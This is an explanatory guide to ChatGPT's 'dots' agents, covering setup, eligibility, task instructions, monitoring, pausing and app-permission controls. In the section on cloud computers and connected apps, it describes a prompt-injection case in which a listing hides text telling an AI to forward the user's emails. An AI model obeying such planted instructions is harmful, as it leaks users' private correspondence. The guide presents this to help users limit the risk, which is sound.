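# ChatGPT dots: setup, app connections, task controls and user oversight

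## What a dot is and how to set one up

A dot is an AI assistant in OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. The user gives it a goal, and it can keep working on that goal after the conversation stops, using its own computer and any email, calendar or file services the user has linked. OpenAI released dots to subscribers on its more expensive plans on September 29, 2026, and to subscribers on the $20-a-month Plus plan on December 2. *Getting started with your dot*, OpenAI's main help page for the product, calls the dot "proactive" (as of December 4, 2026), meaning that it may start work without a new request.

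Settings therefore matter more for a dot than for a chatbot. Someone who reads each answer as it appears can catch mistakes immediately, but if a dot goes through their email overnight, they depend on what they allowed beforehand and what they can find out and undo the next day. OpenAI gives users many controls for this, but these amount to oversight only if users can know what the dot does, prevent what they do not want, and stop or correct it.

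### How a dot differs from a chat, a scheduled task and agent mode

OpenAI has kept ChatGPT's earlier ways of getting work done alongside dots. In November 2026, OpenAI's index of help articles, *ChatGPT*, still had separate entries for dots, scheduled tasks and agent mode. The three differ in who starts the work, where it happens and when it ends.

To start an ordinary chat, the user types a message and sends it. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT* gives no other instructions for a first conversation. ChatGPT does the work within that conversation and stops after answering until the user writes again.

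The user writes the instruction for a scheduled task once, and the task runs at a set time, either once or at intervals. In the August 25, 2026 entry of its *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, OpenAI also announced tasks that start when a Gmail message arrives, when someone posts in a chosen channel of the workplace chat service Slack, or when a proposed code change on GitHub is updated. These run in ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT for longer jobs. Each run ends when its instruction is complete, and any step that needs the user's consent waits until the user has looked at it.

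In agent mode, which is older than dots, the user gives ChatGPT one job in a conversation, and ChatGPT carries it out on websites and in apps the user has given it access to. The agent stops when the job is finished, unless the user sets the job to repeat daily, weekly or monthly, according to OpenAI's help page for the mode.

A dot can take on a single job or a standing task, which is a continuing responsibility with no natural end. It works on its own computer and continues until the user pauses or deletes it. The user starts it by giving it a goal, and after that the dot may start work itself. OpenAI's December 2 announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, gives the example of a dot that notices an unexpected increase in an internet bill and looks for a better deal.

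A dot differs less from an email-triggered task than the marketing suggests, since both run unattended. In a scheduled task, the user specifies the event and the response to it. A dot decides which of the many items in an inbox to act on, and the user finds out afterwards whether it chose well. The bill example is OpenAI's own illustration of the product, not a test result. *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026), a guide to the rollout from the small news site Thesis9, applies that caution to the whole list of examples.

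### The cloud computer, connected apps and prompt injection

A dot works on a cloud computer that OpenAI runs, separate from the user's laptop or phone. *OpenAI’s Dots*, Voorhees's hands-on account from October 2026 for the Apple news site MacStories, describes it as a virtual Linux computer, meaning one simulated inside a data center. Because the work happens there, it can continue after the user closes the app, and the conversation looks the same on every device. For the same reason, a new dot cannot open files on the user's own computer. Voorhees had to grant his dot access to his Mac as a separate step.

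The dot also has a cloud browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers too. This browser keeps its own sessions, so signing in to a shop or bank on a laptop does not sign the dot in.

A connected app is an outside service, such as email or file storage, that the user has linked to ChatGPT. OpenAI often calls these links plugins, and it counted more than 4,000 of them in October, according to Digital Matters' *How to Set Up a ChatGPT Dot* (2026). A dot can take read and write actions with a connected app. A read action, such as searching an inbox or opening a calendar, retrieves information without changing the service. A write action changes something outside the dot's workspace, for instance by sending, editing, deleting or buying.

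One of OpenAI's December examples includes both read and write actions. A dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The first two steps are read actions. The refund request is a write action, and in this example it requires approval, which is the user's consent to a particular action before the dot takes it.

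Even reading carries a risk called prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, an email or a file to redirect an AI agent. A language model receives both its user's requests and the contents of a web page as text, and it has no certain way to tell which instructions to follow. In another of OpenAI's examples, a dot watches apartment listings. Strangers write those listings, and one could include a line, in type too faint for a person to notice, telling any AI that reads it to forward the user's recent emails to some address. The dot could do this only if it had access to read and send the user's email. If it did, only its own resistance to the instruction and the checks around it could prevent the emails from being sent.

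OpenAI had already warned of this attack for agent mode, which can also reach emails, files and account settings once the user grants access. In December, the company's position was that its protections against hidden instructions reduce the risk for dots but do not remove it, according to *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a guide to the new sign-in feature from the security site Xcelcor.

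### From the September launch to the December release

OpenAI presented dots at DevDay, its annual developer conference. *Introducing dots*, the launch announcement of September 29, called them "always-on agents"; by December the usual phrase was "proactive assistant". The *ChatGPT release notes* entry for the same date as the announcement limited dots to Pro subscribers and holders of Business Premium seats, aged 18 and older, in supported markets. Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK had to wait. Enterprise customers got a beta version that stayed off unless an administrator turned it on. Dots ran on GPT-6 Astra. Users could create one only in the desktop app or a desktop browser.

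OpenAI lifted the restrictions in stages. From October 9, users could create a dot in the mobile app, according to Digital Matters. In November, OpenAI tested dots with a selected group of Plus subscribers, and on November 18 it switched the default for Enterprise workspaces from off to on. On December 2, it opened dots to Plus subscribers and extended them to the EEA, the UK and Switzerland. Until then, a dot on a personal account had required a Pro subscription, which starts at $100 a month, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026).

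Dots are now available with Standard seats, according to the December 4 help page, so much of the advice from the autumn is wrong. In mid-October OpenAI was still emailing Business customers that dots came only with Premium seats, and setup guides from those weeks repeat this.

### Who can have a dot in December 2026

| Plan | Dot included? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Free, Go | No | OpenAI has set no date |
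| Plus | Yes, since December 2 | Aged 18 or older, in a supported region; gradual rollout |
| Pro | Yes | Aged 18 or older, in a supported region, now including the EEA, the UK and Switzerland |
| Business Standard | Yes | Supported region and eligible workspace; one personal dot, with usage limits |
| Business Premium | Yes | Supported region and eligible workspace |
| Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare | Yes, by default since November 18 | Eligible workspace; an administrator can opt out; one personal dot per member |

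Thesis9 found that OpenAI had not published a country-by-country list of supported regions for dots by December 3. Workspaces that keep their data or run their models in the United Arab Emirates cannot have dots. OpenAI says a workspace's encryption settings and its requirements about where data stays can also make dots unavailable.

The limit of one dot annoyed Voorhees, an early user, who wanted to keep work and private errands apart. His day's business with a single dot became one long thread that he could not search. OpenAI told him that it planned to allow several dots. He suspected that the company was keeping the limit to save server capacity, since use of dots did not yet count against anyone's subscription. The December help page still limits each workspace member to one personal dot, as distinct from the "specialist dots" that OpenAI also offers organizations.

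For Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare customers, dots are now available by default. Through November 18, in what OpenAI called an admin preview, members could use dots only if an administrator had enabled them for their role. Since then, members have been able to use them unless an administrator turns them off. Each member still has to create their own dot, so by default the individual, rather than the organization, decides whether an assistant may work inside company email and files. Thesis9 reports that Enterprise customers pay nothing extra through January 13, 2027, and that charges for enabled dots begin on January 14.

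### Setting up a dot, step by step

The most reliable way to start is to open chatgpt.com/dots in a desktop browser after signing in to the right account and workspace. The desktop app also works, including on Windows. On a phone, the user needs the latest ChatGPT app for iOS or Android, because dots do not run in mobile browsers. The app shows either a Dot tab or Dots in the sidebar. *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Plus and Pro users are also getting a redesigned mobile app, so the layout may vary for a while.

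ChatGPT then leads the user through a series of prompts, and the dot introduces itself at the end. These details come from a Digital Matters walkthrough that was current as of October 16, so individual screens may have changed since.

1. *Name and appearance.* Every dot has a handle, at first the user's name followed by "-dot". If the user gives the dot a name, that name replaces the word "dot" in the handle. The user also picks a character or a pet as its picture, or has the dot make one, and can change both later through the pencil icon on the dot's profile. A plain name helps if colleagues are going to meet the dot in a shared Slack channel.
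2. *Access.* The user decides which connected apps the dot may use and reviews the permissions that each one requests.
3. *Limits.* In Custom Rules, OpenAI's name for the user's own instructions on the subject, the user can set down what the dot may do alone and what needs approval.
4. *A first goal.* The user tells the dot what they want done and supplies the background it needs.

The user can take these steps in any order. Digital Matters recommends writing the rules before the first real task, leaving the user's own computer disconnected, and connecting only one app, such as email for a weekly inbox summary. Voorhees instead started by giving his dot tasks, and it asked for access to each tool when a task called for it, at a pace he found natural. His way is easier and ties every permission to a visible purpose, but the user has to decide about access when refusing would hold up the job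 they have just asked for. Writing the rules first at least makes the user think about limits before a task depends on the decision.

Most of the setup choices are optional. The user has to create the dot, complete the prompts and, to have any particular task done, give it a goal. They can keep the dot's existing name and leave every app unconnected. Without apps, the dot can still use its cloud computer but will have little information about the user's affairs. OpenAI's default on access is cautious. In Voorhees's account, a new dot could not reach anything beyond its own machine, including the tools he had already connected to ChatGPT, until he allowed it to.

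According to OpenAI, a dot "starts with context from ChatGPT memory", the store of details that ChatGPT has kept from the user's earlier conversations. If the user has asked ChatGPT about a house move, an illness or a difficult manager, the dot may already have some of those details before it receives its first instruction. It then learns how the user likes to work and saves memories of its own.

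This saves users from explaining everything again. It is also a good reason to review ChatGPT's memory before creating a dot and remove anything that shouldn't inform an assistant that can send messages. Under rules OpenAI announced in August, a temporary chat creates no memories unless the user saves it, and a project set to project-only memory keeps its contents out of the memory that other chats use. OpenAI wrote these rules for chats. They probably keep the same content from dots, but that is an inference.

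OpenAI suggests using the first instruction to give the dot a project the user wants help completing. The help page lists three examples: preparing a presentation from data and customer feedback and updating it as new information comes in; turning an interview transcript into show notes and social media posts; and improving an app, from planning the change to testing the code. The user can inspect the results of all three before anyone else sees them, which makes them better first jobs than the refund request or the shift rota in the December announcement, where a mistake would affect other people. A user who changes their mind can pause the dot at any point.

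### If a Plus subscriber cannot find the dot

OpenAI wrote on December 2 that dots were "now available globally" on Plus. But the rollout is gradual, and some eligible subscribers will not see them for a while. OpenAI's help page lists a few checks for these subscribers. They should first confirm that they are signed in to the account with the Plus subscription and are in their personal workspace, not an employer's. Then they should open chatgpt.com/dots.

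Thesis9, paraphrasing OpenAI's guidance, adds that the user should do this in a desktop browser and should update the app if they are looking on a phone. If all of that is in order, the rollout most likely hasn't reached the account yet, and the user can only wait. OpenAI asks people to contact support if a dot they already had has disappeared, an error message appears, or they believe they should have access by now.

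People who downgrade from Pro to Plus keep their dot, with the lower usage limits of Plus, if dots are already available on their Plus account. Otherwise, the dot pauses.

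## Giving a dot tasks, following its work and pausing it

A task is any work that the user gives a dot. It may be a single job, a scheduled check or a standing task. In practice, these differ in when the work stops.

A user could give a dot three kinds of task about a household's internet bill. "Find out why my March bill is higher than February's" is a single job, which ends when the dot has read both bills and reported the reason. "Look at my bill on the 5th of every month" is a scheduled check, which the dot completes each month until the schedule reaches an end date or the user removes it. "Make sure I'm not overpaying for internet" is a standing task. It stays open because a fair price today may be a poor one by summer, and the dot chooses when to check again.

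Scheduled checks and standing tasks are easy to forget, so an instruction for continuing work should include an end, such as a date or an event. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, the help page for ordinary scheduled tasks, shows a birthday reminder with its end date set to never. That suits a birthday, but an apartment hunt ends when the user signs a lease. A dot watching the listings won't detect this unless the user tells it or it finds the lease in their email.

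### Writing the instruction

OpenAI's help page says to give a dot a goal, meaning the result the user wants, and any context it would otherwise have to guess. For an apartment hunt, Keverenge suggests a budget and a list of must-haves. A dot also draws on ChatGPT's memory, which may be out of date. If the user's old address is still there, the dot could compare internet providers that don't serve the new one. Restating the facts a task depends on can help prevent this.

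Continuing work also needs a schedule. Users can change the timing of an ordinary scheduled task in ChatGPT's Scheduled view and choose how they are notified about it under Settings > Notifications. It is unconfirmed whether a dot's recurring checks appear in the same view, so it is safer to include the timing in the instruction, then ask the dot what it will check and when it will next do so.

For a simple check, an ordinary scheduled task may be enough. A Plus or Pro subscriber whose provider emails the bill could have ChatGPT respond to that email instead of using a dot. However, a task triggered by the email won't run if the bill never arrives, whereas a check on a fixed date can reveal that it is missing.

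### A dot told to watch an internet bill

OpenAI's own example of the internet bill shows how much depends on the wording of a task. Suppose a user has connected the email account where the bills arrive, and types this:

> Keep an eye on my internet bill and find me something better if it goes up.

A friend would know roughly what this means, and the dot will probably do something reasonable with it. But the user has left nearly every decision to the dot. A precise version takes a few minutes longer:

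> My internet costs $70 a month, including tax and router rental. On the 5th of each month, find the newest bill from my provider in my email. If the total is more than $73, tell me the same day, with the new price and the reason given on the bill. Then find up to three offers at my address with speeds of at least 300 megabits per second, and give the total cost of each over two years, including installation. Do not contact any company, fill in any form or change my plan. If the total is between $67 and $73, or you can't find a new bill, send me one line saying so. Stop after the check on June 5, 2027, and tell me you have stopped.

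| Decision | Left open by the vague version | Settled by the precise version |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an increase | Any rise, or only a large one, compared with last month or last year | A total above $73 |
| How often to look | As often as the dot sees fit | On the 5th of each month |
| When to report | At once, or only after finding another deal | The same day for an increase; one line otherwise |
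| What counts as better | Any balance of price, speed and contract length | Two-year cost, at a minimum speed |
| How far to go | Perhaps a search, perhaps a request to the provider for a discount | A search only |
| When to stop | Never | After the check on June 5, 2027 |

Comparing each bill with a fixed price of $70 lets the dot detect gradual increases. If the bill rises by $2 every month, a dot that compares each bill with the previous one will never find a rise of more than $3, even though the user is paying $24 a month more after a year. Measured against $70, the increase passes the limit in the second month, when the bill reaches $74. The two-year total accounts for price rises after introductory offers. A plan that costs $50 a month in the first year and $90 in the second comes to $1,680, exactly what the user would pay by keeping the current plan.

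The ban on contacting companies lets the dot do research without making commitments. Caswell makes the same distinction in Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* (2026). She is happy to have an assistant that acts without waiting for her, but she separates finding a better internet deal from signing up with a new provider. The dot still has to interpret a ban written into a task, so an important ban belongs in Custom Rules as well.

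A precise instruction can also miss changes it doesn't mention. If the provider keeps the price at $70 but halves the speed, a dot following the precise instruction will report that nothing has changed. The vague version might have caught this. Adding a sentence such as "Also tell me about any other change to my plan" makes the dot more likely to report it. The dot still has to judge which email is the real bill and whether an advertised offer is available at the address, so the user should open the bill and the offer before acting on its report.

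### Following the work and looking back at it

The main place to follow a dot's work is its profile. According to Keverenge, the profile shows what the dot is working on, what it is monitoring in the background and what it has finished, and lets the user remove tasks they no longer need. Dots also have their own tab in the redesigned mobile app. *OpenAI Brings Dots to Its $20 ChatGPT Plus Plan* (Levytam, 2026) describes the redesign as adding a customizable tab bar and a new way to track background tasks. For most of the month, the bill check would presumably appear among the tasks the dot is monitoring. If it doesn't appear at all, the user can ask the dot whether it has kept the task.

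Some users can also follow their dot by text message. On October 28, OpenAI began testing this with Pro subscribers in the US, who can turn it on under Texting in the dot's profile. It works through iMessage on an iPhone or RCS, the successor to SMS, on an Android phone. The dot can exchange texts only with its user. Linq, an outside messaging company, carries the messages, which is relevant to anyone who uses the dot for sensitive matters. Whether OpenAI has extended texting to Plus is unconfirmed.

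The dot can send texts without being asked, with updates that OpenAI says "may be relevant". The dot therefore selects which updates to send, and it may have done work on days when it sends no texts.

Keverenge describes a summary of what the dot is responsible for, which is useful for finding forgotten tasks. A full record would also list the emails the dot opened, the websites it visited and the actions it tried, each with a time. It is unconfirmed whether dots keep such a record for the user. OpenAI presents visibility as part of the product's safety. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) has a section headed "Control your information and follow the work".

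Elsewhere in ChatGPT, users can see more than a list of tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Training*, a set of short courses, tells users of scheduled tasks to "review every run in the Scheduled tab". GPT-6 Pro, a model in ordinary chat, can use several agents on one request, and since October 16 users have been able to open a completed task to see what each agent did, according to OpenAI's release notes.

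A user can ask the dot what it did. The answer is useful, but it comes from the same system that may have made a mistake, so the connected services offer a better check. An email the dot sent should be in the sent folder, many document services keep earlier versions of a file, and a shop sends an order confirmation. Reading is harder to reconstruct afterwards than sending or buying, because a dot that only reads an email or a document may leave nothing that the user can find.

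### Giving feedback and changing direction

According to OpenAI's help page, users can review the dot's work and "give feedback or change direction as you go". Feedback on one piece of work can also apply to another. In the example of show notes and social media posts made from an interview, the dot carries the user's edits across the drafts. OpenAI also has a 15-minute walkthrough, "Personalize your dot", on giving context, setting expectations and refining the work through feedback.

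A dot learns how its user likes to work, so it helps to say whether a correction applies to one task or to later ones too. "This comparison left out the installation fee" could be meant either way, while "Include installation fees whenever you compare prices" is clearly a lasting preference. The distinction matters most for exceptions. A user who tells the dot to ignore one high bill because it includes a technician's visit does not want it to ignore high bills in general.

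The user can redirect the dot by telling it what to change, even while a task is under way. If the household moves in March, the user might write, "We have a new address and a new provider. Replace the old bill check with one for the new account, starting from $60." Without the word "replace", the dot might keep both checks and report every month that it can't find the old provider's bill. The user can look at the profile afterwards to see whether the old task is gone.

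A new instruction affects only what the dot does next. It does not recall an email already sent or cancel an order already placed, so the user has to deal with those in the service the dot used.

### Usage limits

For the first month after the September 29 launch, work by dots did not count toward the allowances of eligible Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. OpenAI promised to publish terms for each plan after that. According to its help page as of December 4, a personal dot on a Business Standard seat is subject to usage limits. The figures are unconfirmed, as is whether a standing task stops, slows down or waits when the user reaches a limit.

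Users should therefore not treat autumn reports of free use as current. A monthly bill needs only one check a month, and a dot that looks every hour would check about 720 times for almost no extra benefit. For people who can't have a dot, OpenAI has published a limit on ordinary scheduled tasks. In August, Free users could have three active tasks, each running at most once a day.

### Ending a task, pausing the dot and deleting it

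The narrowest way to stop a dot is to remove one task, either from the profile or by telling the dot to drop it. In the bill example, this ends the monthly check and should not affect the dot's other tasks. The dot presumably still has access to the email account it was using, so if no other task needs that account, the user should also disconnect the app separately.

A schedule may belong to an ordinary scheduled task rather than to the dot. OpenAI says the user can pause, edit or delete such a task from the task panel in its conversation. Pausing is better if the task will be useful again, because the user won't have to rewrite it. OpenAI also lets each recipient of a shared task make an independent copy, so deleting the original probably won't stop the copies.

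To stop all of a dot's work temporarily, the user can pause the dot itself, which OpenAI says they can do "at any time". Pausing is the right first step when something looks wrong and the user doesn't yet know which task is responsible. The user may also need to remove the dot's access, because Xcelcor reports that a dot stays signed in to a website until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* covers the separate controls for app connections. In an emergency, a cautious user would pause the dot, then disconnect the affected app or end the website session, before working out what happened.

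A user who no longer wants a dot can delete it, but should first copy out any files they want to keep. App connections belong to the user's ChatGPT account, so they may well remain after the dot is deleted. The user should remove any they no longer need.

As of early December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether a dot finishes an action already under way when the user removes the task or pauses the dot. Someone who pauses a dot while it is sending ten emails should check the sent folder to see which ones, if any, went out. It is also unconfirmed what happens to files on the cloud computer when a task ends or the user deletes the dot, and how long OpenAI keeps any copies, so a user with sensitive files should not assume that deleting the dot removes them.

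### When work stops without the user's decision

Work can also stop when the user wants it to continue. At launch, dots ran on GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI introduced that model on September 3, it described extra monitoring for cases where an agent may have misunderstood its instructions. If the monitoring detects a possible misunderstanding, OpenAI may pause or stop the conversation so the user can review it and decide what to do. That notice was about the model in general, and it is unconfirmed how the monitoring applies to a dot's background work in December.

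In a workplace, an administrator can also interrupt ordinary scheduled tasks. OpenAI warns that if an administrator withdraws permission for event-triggered tasks, affected tasks can no longer process new events and may pause when they next run. A member who used such a task to catch urgent customer emails would need another way to watch for them.

The user may not learn why something stopped. *When questioned, ChatGPT explicitly acknowledged that it could not determine why* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes a scheduled task that ran on October 16 and was already disabled when Hetzscholdt asked about it the next day. ChatGPT still had the task's instructions but could not tell him when or why it had been switched off. This is weak evidence about dots because it concerns one ordinary scheduled task and ChatGPT wrote the account itself. It still shows why the precise bill instruction requires a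 line every month. If the dot writes only when the price goes up, the user cannot tell a steady price from a check that has stopped running. If a monthly line is expected on the 5th and doesn't arrive, the user has a reason to open the dot's profile.

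## Connecting apps and managing their permissions

For the monthly bill check to work, the dot must be able to read the email account where the bills arrive. The user therefore connects a whole mailbox for the sake of one bill a month, and that mailbox may also hold medical letters, password resets and years of private correspondence. What the dot can do in the mailbox depends on the mail service, the user's ChatGPT settings and, at work, an administrator.

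OpenAI's detailed rules on app connections, as of late August and October 2026, cover ChatGPT as a whole and do not mention dots, so several points about dots remain unconfirmed.

### Connecting an account

As of October, connecting an app takes four steps, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*:

1. Open Settings > Plugins and select the app, or the plugin that includes it. A plugin is a package that can contain one or more apps.
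2. Select "Install plugin" if that button appears, then "Connect". Installing a plugin does not replace the sign-in that follows.
3. Sign in with the provider, meaning the company that runs the service, such as Google or Microsoft.
4. Review the services and permissions that ChatGPT requests, and approve them on the provider's own screen.

In the last step of connecting Google apps, the user must approve every permission OpenAI requests, even though the screen lets them select permissions individually. Anyone who leaves one out gets the message "ChatGPT needs all requested permissions" and has to try again with all of them selected. The user can still leave out whole services with "Select fewer apps", for example to connect Gmail without Google Drive.

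Apple's services need a different kind of sign-in. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI Adds iCloud Calendar and Mail Plugins and Dot Texting*, reports that the iCloud plugins OpenAI released in late October require an app-specific password, a separate password that Apple issues for one outside program.

The choice of account also limits what a dot can find. If the user connects a personal account, the dot can't use it to open files or messages that only the work account can access. Some apps accept several accounts at once, and the user can add another under Connected accounts on the app's page in Settings. It then helps to name the account in the instruction, as in "Look for the bill in my personal Gmail, not my work account." Otherwise the dot may search the wrong mailbox or, worse, write to someone from the wrong address.

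An employer with ChatGPT Enterprise can ask OpenAI to stop people from connecting accounts on the company's email domain to personal ChatGPT workspaces. The restriction covers only supported apps and does not automatically cut off existing connections, so a personal dot that already reads an employee's work email could continue to do so.

### Does a dot inherit apps already connected to ChatGPT?

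Judging by accounts from October, a new dot probably can't use apps already connected to ChatGPT until the user gives it access. Voorhees had to do this for his new dot, and the Digital Matters walkthrough includes the choice in setup. OpenAI's December help page refers only to "the apps you connect", which could describe either separate or automatic access, so it is unconfirmed whether a dot created in December still starts without access.

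Before giving a dot any work, a user can test whether it can reach a connected app by asking for something harmless, such as the subject line of the newest email. If the dot answers correctly, it has access to the mailbox. Until the user has tested this, it is safer to assume that the dot can reach every app connected to the same ChatGPT account.

### What has to allow an email before a dot can send it

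Suppose a user asks the dot to read their internet bill and send the provider a complaint if the price has gone up. The dot needs separate permission for reading and sending, and every layer in the table has to allow each action.

| Layer | Reading the bill | Sending the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| The user's rights in the mail service | The user can open the mailbox | The user can send from that address |
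| The access granted to ChatGPT | The connection includes reading email | The connection includes sending email |
| Workspace limits (at work only) | An administrator has left the app and its reading actions on | An administrator has left the sending action on |
| The app's permission setting in ChatGPT, here "Allow read actions" | ChatGPT reads without asking | ChatGPT asks first |

ChatGPT cannot send an email if any required permission is missing. For example, an employee may be able to read a shared customer-service mailbox but not send from it. ChatGPT cannot send from it either, even if the user approves the message, because approval in ChatGPT does not expand the connected account's rights. An administrator can also switch off sending, which blocks the email even if the user's account has the right to send.

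The permission setting in ChatGPT is weaker than its name suggests. The user's rights, the granted access and the workspace limits decide whether ChatGPT can send email at all, while the permission setting mainly decides when ChatGPT asks first. As of late August, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* listed four options:

- *Always ask:* ChatGPT asks before reading anything or making a change.
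- *Allow read actions:* ChatGPT reads without asking but asks before making a change.
- *Allow low-risk actions:* ChatGPT approves low-risk actions automatically. It may ask about riskier ones or refuse them.
- *Allow all actions:* ChatGPT takes any supported action without asking again. This option exists only for some individual apps and accounts, and OpenAI warns that it carries elevated risk.

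"Allow read actions" is a sensible choice for the bill check. The dot can open the bill while the user is asleep, and ChatGPT should still ask before sending anything. "Always ask" might leave the check waiting for an answer every month. With "Allow low-risk actions", the user relies on OpenAI's systems to identify harmless actions. OpenAI lists sending an email as an example of an action that may need extra review, but it doesn't promise that ChatGPT will ask about every email.

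With "Allow read actions" selected, ChatGPT can still send email if the user has granted it that permission, and one careless approval is enough for it to do so. Private Gmail users may be unable to withhold this permission, because they have to approve Google's whole list of permissions together. A company can set a firmer limit than a private subscriber can, because an administrator can switch off individual actions for a workspace.

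Private subscribers can limit which emails the dot can read by using a second email account. For example, they can set their main account to forward only internet bills to the second account, then connect the second account instead of the main one. The dot might still send something from the second account, but if a hidden instruction in an email misleads it, the only messages it can leak through that connection are bills.

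How the four options combine with a dot's Custom Rules is unconfirmed. Workspace agents, another kind of assistant that organizations can set up in ChatGPT, have their own safety settings for actions, and dots may have them too. A user who never wants an email sent without approval should therefore write that into Custom Rules as well as choosing a cautious app permission.

### Reviewing and narrowing access

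Users can review their connections in Settings > Plugins. Selecting an app shows its connected accounts, if the app supports more than one. Permissions, on the same page, sets the default for all apps. To set a different permission for one account, the user opens that account's menu (•••), selects Settings and changes Permissions. Someone with two email accounts could choose "Always ask" for the one with medical letters and "Allow read actions" for the one with bills.

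Users can also change these settings during a task. When ChatGPT asks to take an action, someone using a personal account may see "Always allow" beside the option to approve it once. Choosing "Always allow" lets ChatGPT take supported future actions through that account without asking again, and it is easy to choose in a hurry and forget. OpenAI does not offer this option to members of managed workspaces or for actions that need additional safety review. To undo it, the user can select "Default" in the account's permission setting.

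A user can narrow access further by connecting fewer services or fewer accounts. This is more reliable than asking the dot to ignore part of a mailbox, because the dot could misunderstand that instruction but cannot open email in an account that isn't connected.

### Disconnecting an account, and what remains

To withdraw access, the user opens Settings > Plugins, selects the app, opens the menu beside the account and chooses Disconnect. OpenAI says this stops future access through that account. Other accounts connected to the same app stay connected. Uninstalling a plugin can disconnect every account connected through it. Users worried about a connection can also unlink ChatGPT from the provider's side, if the provider allows it.

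None of this removes information that has already left the app. Suppose a dot reads a hospital letter in the user's email, discusses it in a conversation and saves a summary as a file. If the user then disconnects the mailbox, the dot can no longer open the letter there, but the conversation and the summary remain. ChatGPT may also have remembered something from the letter.

| Step | What changes | What remains |
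|---|---|---|
| Choose a stricter app permission | ChatGPT asks more often | The connection and all the access it includes |
| Disconnect the account | No future access through that account | Conversations, including archived ones; saved files; memories |
| Delete a conversation or a ChatGPT memory | That copy is gone from ChatGPT | The connection and any other copies |
| Turn off Memory | ChatGPT and the dot stop sharing memories | The connection and whatever the dot already remembers |

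When clearing up, it is better to disconnect the mailbox before deleting copies of the letter from conversations, files and memories. If the mailbox is still connected, the dot could reread the letter and save its contents again.

The dot's own memory is the hardest part to clear. According to an OpenAI help page that Xcelcor quoted in early December, users "currently cannot view, delete, or directly modify individual dot memories". A user can ask the dot to forget a hospital letter, for example, but has no list of memories to confirm that it did. Requiring approval before the dot sends anything doesn't help, because the dot can remember the letter just from reading it. The dependable precaution is not to connect very private accounts at all.

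### Memory, sharing with apps and model training

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory can draw on content from connected apps, such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Some apps and sensitive sources prevent ChatGPT from saving new memories. Where they don't, a detail from an email could influence an unrelated chat weeks later, even if the dot never copied it into a conversation. ChatGPT and the dot share memories, so the detail could also influence the dot's work.

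When ChatGPT uses an app, it may also send the app relevant parts of the conversation and, if Memory is on, relevant memories, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*. The app may also receive the user's IP address and approximate location. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the design service Canva for a business flyer, and Canva may use ChatGPT's memory that the user has a dog-walking business. This saves the user some typing, but they might be less comfortable sharing a memory about an illness. The app's own privacy policy governs the information it receives.

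ChatGPT can also use what it finds in an app to write web searches. This could help with the bill check, because a search for cheaper internet has to include at least the user's area. But the user may not see which details from an email went into a search. An instruction such as "Search by postcode only, and leave out my name and account number" makes the dot less likely to include unnecessary details, but the dot may not follow it.

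On personal plans, the "Improve the model for everyone" setting, under Settings > Data Controls, determines whether OpenAI may use information from connected apps to train its models. Xcelcor, citing OpenAI's help pages in December, reports that the setting also covers the actions a dot takes. Some data sources, including Google services, have additional rules. Turning the setting off does not stop the dot from reading an app or remembering what it found there, because OpenAI treats permissions, memory and training as separate choices.

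OpenAI does not train its models on data from Business, Enterprise and Edu workspaces by default. This makes a work account more private from OpenAI, but not necessarily from the employer. According to OpenAI, running a Business workspace does not by itself let an administrator read members' private chats. Some Enterprise and Edu organizations can see more through the Compliance Platform, OpenAI's system for reviewing workspace records. Depending on the product and the administrator's permissions, these records can include conversations, requests sent to apps with related response information, and when members connected or disconnected accounts.

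How much of a dot's background work appears in these records is unconfirmed, but an employee who connects a personal mailbox to a work dot could be giving the employer a record of what the dot looked up there. For this reason, it is better to connect personal accounts to a personal dot.

### Controls for workplace administrators

OpenAI's help article for administrators, *Managing dots in ChatGPT workspaces*, covers access to dots, personal dots, what the dots' computers can do, connected apps and messaging. The exact settings are unconfirmed, including whether administrators can allow an app in ordinary chats but block it for dots. The controls for apps in ChatGPT as a whole are better documented and fairly fine-grained.

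An administrator can first decide who gets an app. Business administrators can set an app's availability only for the whole workspace, while Enterprise and Edu administrators can also set it by role. OpenAI's *Manage Connected Applications in ChatGPT* (May 2026), written for school districts' technical staff, suggests limiting sensitive systems to approved roles and giving pilot apps only to a test group. For most apps, each member still has to sign in to their own account.

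Administrators can switch off individual actions within an app. For example, the school guide describes disabling the list of recent files while leaving search available. If an email app offers sending as a separate action, administrators could let staff search their mail through ChatGPT but not send any. Since June 8, according to OpenAI's release notes, administrators have also been able to choose when ChatGPT asks members before using connected apps, with a workspace default and exceptions for particular apps.

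Some controls limit which content ChatGPT can access. The December list of help articles in OpenAI's *Connected apps* includes instructions for restricting shared drives in Google Drive and for excluding Outlook emails with chosen sensitivity labels. A law firm could, for example, exclude every email labeled "Privileged", provided staff label their emails correctly. OpenAI offers these controls only in Enterprise workspaces where they are enabled, and they do not extend anyone's access beyond what their Google or Microsoft account allows.

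Administrators also need to check whether an app uses sync. With sync on, ChatGPT indexes selected content in advance so it can find it faster, rather than requesting it from the connected service only when someone asks. OpenAI warns that restricting an app's direct actions does not necessarily limit what ChatGPT retrieves from synced data. For example, an administrator could switch off live file searches and still leave the same documents available through the index. Sync can also continue for other authorized users after one member disconnects. The school guide advises against using sync for highly sensitive material or while an app is still on trial. Whether dots can draw on synced data is unconfirmed.

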